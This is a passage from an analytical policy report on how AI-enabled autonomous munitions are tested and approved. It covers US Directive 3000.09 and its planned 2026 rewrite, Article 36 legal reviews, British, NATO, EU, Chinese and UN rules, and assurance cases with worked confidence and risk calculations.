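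Such systems must still be tested when they are part of a weapon, because Directive 3000.09 applies to them. Their testers are required to be rigorous but have little instruction on how to do it. The omission looks more important now than in 2024, since generative models have spread through the armed forces much faster than methods for testing them.

### The order to rewrite the policy

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best available guide to American policy.

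Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as shifting priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. That doesn't show which testing rules, if any, the Pentagon will drop. A yearly review could even strengthen the rules, since the last revision took more than ten years and methods for attacking AI change much faster.

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human in the loop in the usual sense of the phrase. It defines autonomous weapons by their ability to attack without further human intervention, and sets out how to get them approved. But in June, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a Pentagon official who said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". If officials believe a person will check every target, they may demand less evidence about the recogniser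 than the munition needs.

People outside the Pentagon disagree about how much to change its definitions of autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions but keeping their basic structure. CSIS proposes treating the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system.

The wider definition would bring more software under the directive's testing rules. Those rules currently apply only to weapons, which would seem to exclude a program that only recommends targets to a person. NOTUS reports that troops have used generative models to help identify likely targets in the war in Iran. The DOT&E manual covers AI outside weapons but excludes generative models, so a generative model that only recommends targets could fall outside both documents. NOTUS also reports that American forces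 mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. Whether or not AI contributed, testers of a target-recommending program would want to know how it behaves when its records are out of date.

Suppliers sometimes set their own limits, but these can't reliably replace official testing. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded with coercive measures against the company.

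Congress could make some requirements harder to remove. A deputy secretary signed the 2023 directive, and a successor can replace it without a vote in Congress. A Senate version of the annual defence bill would put parts of the directive's testing rules into law, according to NOTUS. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. Incident reports would be especially valuable because so few failures become public. The bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" in planning attacks but, like the directive, doesn't define those levels. It can become law only if the House agrees to the same text.

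### Speed and independence

The Pentagon has also been reorganising the people who buy autonomous weapons. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a manager for unmanned systems. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo meant to reform the lengthy approval process for weapons that shoot down drones.

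The largest change is a planned Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) attributes the plan to a purchasing system that can't keep pace with the technology. The command should reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Its planners intend to discuss purchasing powers and other "service-like" authorities with Congress by the end of 2026. If Congress doesn't act, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo. The mission statement emphasises building unmanned systems rapidly and cheaply, but doesn't mention testing them.

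It isn't clear how the new command would fit into Directive 3000.09. The 2023 text makes the armed services, defence agencies and Special Operations Command responsible for testing their autonomous weapons and submitting them for review. Other combatant commands' duties mainly concern how they use the weapons. A command that both buys and uses autonomous weapons would need the testing duties too, and the revised directive is the obvious place to assign those duties.

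The case for fast testing is stronger for the munition than for an aircraft that will serve for 40 years. Suppose a software update raises the munition's success rate, but the gain halves every two months because the enemy keeps changing its vehicles. If testing takes three months and troops have to fight without it until then, the army loses about 65% of the update's total benefit, compared with about 15% if testing takes two weeks. Senator Mike Rounds made a similar point about policy, telling NOTUS that new rules may be outdated within six months.

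The calculation assumes that the enemy's vehicles change whether or not the army uses the update. If the enemy reacts only after meeting the new version in combat, a delay postpones the benefit without shrinking it. Releasing updates quickly can also do harm, because an undiscovered fault could reach every munition in the force at once.

The usual reason for independent testing is that developers and buyers both want a programme to succeed. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 so that someone outside the programmes would judge their weapons. Michael Horowitz, the former official who led the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he worries less about a rewrite because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability. Commanders have good reason to reject a munition that misses tanks, but less reason to find out how often it hits civilian vehicles behind enemy lines, where they may never learn of the mistake.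 Outside testers are probably most useful for measuring that second kind of error.

The directive gives DOT&E many tasks, including overseeing standards for operational tests, judging whether the weapons it oversees have met them, and setting standards for collecting data after weapons enter service. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people, saying some of its work was redundant. A 2026 proposal would cut its budget by about two-thirds. The armed services' own test agencies could take over some of the work, but they belong to the organisations that want the weapons.

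Independent testing needn't always take long. Testers can run a new recogniser on a hidden set of pictures overnight, while range flights may take weeks, so they could check every update on the hidden set and save flights for larger changes. But staff have to collect and label new pictures each time the enemy changes its camouflage. Independent testing is also of limited use if nobody acts on the results. Before 2003, operational tests revealed that Patriot tended to misclassify objects, but its developers didn't fully correct the problem.

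### What a weapons lawyer has to predict

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to review each new weapon during development or acquisition to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon requires similar reviews as a matter of policy, including when it modifies an autonomous weapon.

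For the munition, a reviewer would ask roughly these questions:

1. Does a treaty ban this type of weapon?
2. Does the warhead cause unnecessary suffering?
3. Can its users direct it at military targets and limit its effects?
4. Can they use it while distinguishing civilians from fighters, avoiding excessive harm to civilians and taking precautions?

A lawyer can answer the first two questions much as they would for a weapon that a soldier aims. The other two are harder because the munition itself makes part of the decision to fire, so the lawyer has to predict how its software will behave in places and situations that nobody has recorded. With a rifle, the lawyer only needs to know that a soldier can aim it at a lawful target, because the soldier will decide whether to fire.

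The risk that the munition described earlier attacks a civilian vehicle depends heavily on how many are in the area. It recognises 95% of target vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones. If it attacks the first vehicle it flags in a box with five targets and 200 civilian vehicles, the chance that it attacks a civilian one is about 30%. If refugees raise the number of civilian vehicles to 2,000, the chance is about 81%. Both figures look hard to defend, but the second would make it very hard to argue that the munition can tell targets from civilians in that box. The munition and its error rates are the same in both cases, so no reviewer can settle that question from the design alone.

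Reviewers can limit a weapon's approval to certain conditions, such as areas without civilian traffic. The operating envelope then becomes a legal limit as well as a technical one, but the weapon may be unable to detect when it has left the envelope.

Some legal judgements, such as proportionality, don't depend on recognition. To judge proportionality, an attacker compares the civilian harm they expect with the military advantage of the attack. Destroying a tank may be worth more if it is about to fire on friendly troops than if it has broken down. A reviewer working years before the war can check whether commanders will have enough information and control to make that comparison, but can't make it for them.

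Article 36 sets no standard of proof, prescribes no method of testing and doesn't require a state to publish the result. Two governments could examine the same munition, rely on different simulators and reach opposite conclusions, and outsiders wouldn't know why. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) reports on the third in a series of expert meetings on how to carry out such reviews, which suggests that lawyers still have much to resolve.

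### Rules outside the United States

Britain is a party to the protocol and carries out Article 36 reviews. In November 2024 its defence ministry published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI. It applies to military AI in general, from office software to weapons, throughout a system's life, and requires defence organisations to name senior officers responsible for AI. Directive 3000.09 is narrower and specifies more precisely which weapons need approval and who must give it. A British team could use JSP 936 to organise its evidence, but would still have to decide how many decoys and flights are enough.

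NATO has set principles for its members instead of a common approval process. Its reliability principle, adopted in 2021, calls for AI to be tested within clearly defined uses throughout its life. Each member still approves its own weapons, so allies could buy the same munition on the basis of different evidence, even if they planned to use it on the same battlefield.

The EU AI Act has detailed requirements for data quality, accuracy and robustness in high-risk civilian systems, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company also sold the munition's recogniser to border police, it would have to consider the act for the police version, while the military version could fall outside the act even if it used the same network. The act's stated reasons for the exclusion are that national security is the responsibility of member states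 and that international law is a better framework for military AI.

China doesn't appear to have published an equivalent of Directive 3000.09, so outsiders know little about how it tests autonomous weapons. In a 2022 paper for UN talks, it proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features: they are lethal, act without human control throughout a mission, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon would apparently need all five to be banned, so the munition could be exempt, whatever its error rate, if it had a working abort command.

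The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any state can block a decision. A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), says states "should" test autonomous weapons, including through realistic simulations of their use. They should also review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. That wording fits a retrained recogniser better than the American rule about operating states does. But the section on testing doesn't mention an opponent who adapts.

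The same draft would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. Missing data could therefore by itself make a weapon's use unlawful. An army that couldn't predict what the munition would do among refugees could not lawfully use it there, even if nobody had shown that it would cause unlawful harm.

The group changed the text before adopting it on 4 September 2026. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate regretted that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The group's chair said the adopted measures were still based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. Russia saw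 no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. China supported further work on rules within the convention.

The states met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from powers including the United States and Russia prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. The conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

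Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened on the last night of the conference. "Negotiate" became "elaborate", and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was removed. Løvold, who wants a treaty, calls the outcome a setback. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward. Both descriptions may be fair, since the states have agreed to write a text but not on what it should do. Even a binding text might leave testing to each government, and the existing draft contains no error rate, sample size or shared test data that would let one state check another's claims.

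## How is a decision reached on incomplete evidence?

American policy does not define "sufficient confidence", so an official has to judge whether the munition's flights, simulations and expert opinions justify it. Engineers often organise such evidence in an assurance case, the kind of structured argument that UL 4600 requires for driverless cars. When the argument concerns safety, they call it a safety case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea to disasters such as the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Railways, car makers, nuclear operators and armed forces now use safety cases.

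### An assurance case for the munition

Engineers start the case with one top claim and divide it into subclaims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. They also write down their assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, add a deliberate search for defeaters, which are doubts that could overturn a step. Some defeaters are reasons to think the evidence is too weak, such as every flight having taken place in summer. Others are evidence that the claim is false, such as the weapon having attacked a tractor.

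The munition's top claim might be that this version, used inside its operating envelope over the next six months, will destroy enough armoured vehicles without unacceptable risk to civilians or friendly troops. This adapts a general claim that Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose for all of the Pentagon's AI systems. A short version of the case could look like this:

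| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It stays inside its box | Flights and analysis of the runtime monitor | It notices false navigation signals | A red team steers it out of the box | Mostly measurement |
| 2. It recognises the target vehicle | Flights and hidden test pictures | Enemy vehicles look like the test vehicles | Crews weld on extra armour | Measurement and judgement |
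| 3. It rarely attacks civilian vehicles | Flights over traffic in a friendly country | The box holds at most 200 civilian vehicles | Refugees fill the road | Measurement and judgement |
| 4. It withstands the countermeasures tested | Red-team trials | The stand-ins resemble enemy equipment | A captured jammer is ten times stronger | Measurement and judgement |
| 5. Commanders keep to the envelope | Exercises | They have time to check the box | Troops under attack launch it over a town | Mostly judgement |
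| 6. The enemy has no much better countermeasure | Intelligence reports | The enemy hasn't misled the analysts | A new decoy appears | **Judgement alone** |
| 7. Claims 1 to 6 cover every serious way to fail | Experts' list of hazards | The experts thought widely enough | An accident that nobody listed | **Judgement alone** |
| 8. The remaining risk is acceptable | Comparison with other weapons | The comparison uses the right alternative | A better alternative exists | **Judgement alone** |

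Another thousand flights would strengthen the second claim but not the sixth. This is easy to miss in a thick file of test reports, and making it clear is probably the best reason to draw up the case.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking of each piece of evidence how likely it would be if the claim were true, and how likely if the claim were false. One standard measure of its weight is:

weight = (P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

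Here P(e | c) is the probability of seeing evidence e if claim c is true. Suppose the claim is that heated decoys don't fool the munition, and the evidence is 299 clean flights over ground without decoys. Those flights would have gone equally well whether the claim was true or false, so their weight is zero. If the munition would pass a trial against heated decoys 90% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false, a pass has a weight of 0.64. In most cases Bloomfield and Rushby would settle for "low", "medium" and "high", since the probabilities are opinions.

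### Combining confidence across claims

An official who must sign the decision would like a single number for confidence in the whole case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, describe two simple ways to calculate one. The first multiplies together the confidence in each claim, which assumes the claims are independent. The second adds up the doubt about each claim and subtracts the total from 100%, which is more cautious and doesn't assume independence. They expect a reasonable estimate to fall between the two results.

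For the munition, the team might be 95% confident in each of the first five claims and 80% confident in claims 6 and 7. (Claim 8 is a decision about values, so a probability doesn't suit it.) Multiplying gives:

0.95<sup>5</sup> × 0.80<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.50

Adding the doubts gives:

1 − (5 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.20) = 0.35

The team's confidence in the whole case is therefore between 35% and 50%. There is a good chance that at least one of the claims is wrong, but this doesn't mean that the munition fails half the time. Even if testing made the first five claims certain, the product would rise only to 64%, because testing can't remove doubts about the enemy and about hazards that nobody listed.

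These calculations produce low confidence for long arguments. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, every step combines four claims, and confidence of 99% in each claim at the bottom falls to 96% one level up, then to 85%, 52% and finally 7%. Airliners have long, detailed arguments behind them and rarely crash, so the numbers must be far too low, partly because the method ignores redundancy in the aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby use the calculations mainly to find the weak parts of a case.

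More elaborate methods haven't solved the problem. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed 12 of them for NASA and found examples in which nine gave implausible results. They concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to decide whether to field a critical system. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simpler approach, which counts how many of the identified defeaters the team has resolved. The count gives every defeater equal weight, so the munition could score 28 out of 30 with the defeaters about decoys and refugees still unresolved.

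### Confirmation bias and the reply to it

In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites the accident as an example of a "culture of paper safety", in which people write elaborate arguments instead of making a system safe. But Haddon-Cave also concluded that a competent safety case would have saved the aircraft, as Hawkins points out.

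Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, argues that they encourage confirmation bias because the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept this criticism as credible, though they reject some others, such as the claim that engineers only ever write the safety case after they finish the design.

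Defenders reply that writing down each assumption lets someone else attack it. Hawkins would have developers look for challenges to each level of the argument and deal with them before going further, then submit the case to independent reviewers. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false. For the munition, a separate team could use the same flights to try to show that it will hit a bus in its first month.

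A countercase seems a good remedy for one author's bias, but it needs reviewers who are free to disagree. Many engineers can examine the case for an oil platform, whereas the case for a weapon is open only to people with security clearances, most of whom probably work for the ministry that wants it or the company that sells it. They may also share the developers' assumptions about the enemy, and then the case and the countercase would both omit the same decoy.

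### Who accepts the remaining risk

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that evaluators finish with a written statement of how they understand the system, what they think of the case and whether to deploy. The Department of Defense advises programmes to document their risk tolerance and the acceptable range of behaviour before deployment. Setting these limits before seeing the results makes them harder to change afterwards.

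Under long-standing Pentagon practice, the greater the risk, the more senior the official who accepts it. The munition's risk was "Serious" or "High" depending on how its team counted wrongful attacks, so the counting method could determine which official had to accept it. The user representative, who must agree to a high risk, represents soldiers, but nobody in the process represents the passengers on the bus.

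The official also needs a yardstick. In this invented example, an army can use one of three weapons for a month against 100 enemy vehicles, and each vehicle that survives kills one of its soldiers:

| Weapon | Enemy vehicles destroyed | Soldiers killed | Civilian vehicles hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The munition | 60 | 40 | 6 |
| Drones flown by human crews | 30 | 70 | 2 |
| Artillery | 50 | 50 | 12 |

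The munition hits fewer civilian vehicles per enemy vehicle destroyed than the artillery does, but more than the human crews do. It therefore passes if the ministry compares it with the existing artillery and fails if the ministry compares it with a human crew. All three fail an absolute limit of one wrongful attack in 10,000 engagements. If the ministry applied that limit only to new weapons, it would reject the munition and keep using the artillery.

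*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, an article on military ethics, argues that testers should compare an AI weapon with the available alternatives, including people. The effect of rejecting the munition depends on what the army would use instead. If it would use artillery, rejection is hard to defend because it means ten more dead soldiers and six more civilian vehicles hit. If it would use human crews, rejection means 30 more dead soldiers but four fewer civilian vehicles hit, and reasonable people could disagree about that choice even if they trusted every number.

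Decision-makers shouldn't trust every number equally. The army knows its artillery from decades of use, but the figure of six civilian vehicles for the munition is a forecast, and the true number might be two or 30.

### Field it now or keep testing?

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argues for faster testing in wartime. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* reports that he expects AI to need updates within hours or days during a conflict. Without them, it would become outdated, and the enemy could make it worse than having no AI at all. He suggests training people in combat units to test updates themselves, because sending everything back to a central facility would take too long. A unit that ran 20 trials without a failure before accepting an update could rule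 out only failure rates above about 14%, but the trials would still catch an update that had broken the munition.

Shanahan also warns against rushing systems into the field for fear of losing to China, since some won't work as intended and the enemy will try to counter them. The two positions are consistent, because a quick check may be enough for a small update to a weapon that already has a record, during a war in which people would die if the update were delayed. That reasoning doesn't cover a new weapon in peacetime, which has no record and can be tested for longer without soldiers dying in the meantime.

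The Patriot shootings show that an inadequately tested weapon can harm its own side. Soldiers may also refuse to use it. According to Josh Wallin of CNAS, DARPA's dogfighting software behaved in novel ways that excited its developers in simulation but led test pilots to switch it off in the real aircraft. On the risk to civilians, *Just preparation* argues that a state has a moral duty to test such weapons rigorously before deploying them. It adds that talk of an arms race can frighten other states into fielding untested weapons too, so states create some of the urgency themselves.

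A rough calculation shows where the balance lies. Suppose a working munition would save 30 lives a month, and a faulty one would save none and cost 100 lives before the army withdrew it. Another month of testing would find the fault, if there is one, 80% of the time. If p is the probability of a fault, the expected number of lives saved is:

field now: 30(1 − p) − 100p

test first: −0.2 × 100p

Fielding now is better if p is below about 27%. If the army took much longer to notice the fault, and 300 people died instead of 100, fielding now would be better only if p were below about 11%. The calculation counts soldiers and civilians equally, and p is a judgement. But it shows that early fielding is much easier to justify when the army will discover faults quickly.

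### Testing after fielding

The Department of Defense expects future autonomous systems to need testing after they enter service, partly because many of the worst failures are very rare. If a ministry relies on this later testing when it approves the munition, it should plan and fund that testing as part of the approval.

The first release could be limited to 200 munitions, used by one trained unit over open farmland near the front. *Just preparation* supports gradual release and compares it to giving trainee doctors gradually riskier work. Each munition could send its last picture, position and confidence score to a second drone before impact, so that some record survives. The unit would report every unexpected event, including near misses and munitions that turned back. After an update, testers would run the new version on hidden pictures and start another limited release.

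*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends monitoring the safety case itself in operation as one way to manage doubts about the surroundings. For the munition, this means watching the assumptions as well as the results. The ministry could agree on responses in advance:

- If troops capture a new type of decoy, stop using the munition where that decoy might be until the red team has tested it.
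- If reconnaissance finds more than 200 civilian vehicles in a planned box, cancel the launch.
- If the munition attacks friendly troops, ground every copy of that version until investigators know why.
- If the army confirms two attacks on civilian vehicles in the first 200 launches, withdraw that version.

The last trigger is less strict than it looks if the army confirms few of the attacks on civilian vehicles. If 2% of launches ended in such an attack, there would be a 91% chance of at least two in 200 launches. But if the army confirmed only one in five of them, the chance that it would withdraw the munition would be 19%.

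### Why combat feedback is biased

Even with these arrangements, the army often can't confirm what a munition hit, because the wreck may be burnt beyond recognition or lie behind enemy lines. If the enemy accuses the army of hitting a civilian bus, it may dismiss the report as propaganda, and sometimes it will be right.

Some outcomes are also easier to confirm than others. A tank full of ammunition makes a large secondary explosion, and the crew gets credit for destroying it, so someone usually looks for proof. In a hypothetical campaign of 1,000 strikes, 900 hit tanks and 100 hit civilian vehicles. If the army confirms 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, it records 540 tanks and ten civilian vehicles, an error rate of 1.8% when the true rate is 10%. If developers then retrain the recogniser on the confirmed strikes, they will leave out most of the strikes on civilian vehicles,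 which are the mistakes it most needs to learn from.

The best remedy is probably to choose some strikes at random before launch and send a second drone to watch each one. The army should keep the unclear cases in the count. If it watches 50 strikes and finds 30 proper attacks, 2 wrongful ones and 18 that nobody can classify, the wrongful share of those 50 is between 4% and 40%. Dropping the 18 unclear cases would give about 6%, which looks much more certain than it is.

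### Comparing the proposals

Wallin's *Safe and Effective* (CNAS, 2025) concentrates on getting better evidence earlier. It recommends placing operators with developers from the start, requiring suppliers to disclose where they use AI, and turning principles such as equitability into performance measures that testers can check. It also recommends that the Pentagon provide common, validated simulators, possibly with shared models of the enemy. Sharing would save money and help small companies, but if the shared model left out a decoy, every programme that used it would have the same gap in its testing.

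Kapusta and colleagues, several of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, describe a framework for turning evidence into a decision. A programme first prepares its claims and an assurance plan, then gathers evidence until the relevant people accept the top claim, and then maintains that acceptance through monitoring and reassessment. They want one argument to cover safety, security, law and performance, because separate reviews can each pass a system and miss a danger that involves more than one of these areas. For example, a safety board may check a robot's mechanical parts without considering that a pattern made to fool its camera could cause an unsafe manoeuvre.

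GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, makes 13 recommendations for weapon testing in general, and the Pentagon fully agreed with seven.

| Proposal | Main change | What it would add for the munition | What the ministry must still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Earlier contact between developers, testers and operators, and shared test tools | Better evidence for claims 2 to 5 | How much evidence is enough |
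| Kapusta and colleagues | One argument, maintained after fielding | A clear place for each assumption and incident | The acceptable risk and who signs |
| GAO | Testers involved in acquisition plans, repeated testing and continuing user input | Faults found while they are cheap to fix | How to judge a learned recogniser |
| Hawkins | A challenge at each level, then independent review | A more serious attack on claims 6 and 7 | Who is independent enough to review a secret weapon |

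The proposals differ most over process. Wallin told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he worries about the Pentagon "getting bogged down in process" by treating every AI system alike, when software for personnel records needs different tests from a weapon. The framework by Kapusta and colleagues has 15 steps before fielding and ten activities afterwards. They let each programme adapt the work to its system, and they expect clear requirements to speed up approval. That is plausible, since developers currently repeat tests for different offices. However, Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programmes need more detailed guidance before they can apply the framework.

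A ministry could combine CNAS's early testing with the framework's single argument and Hawkins's challenges. It would still have to state how many wrongful attacks are acceptable, name the person who accepts that number, and specify what result would make that person withdraw the munition.
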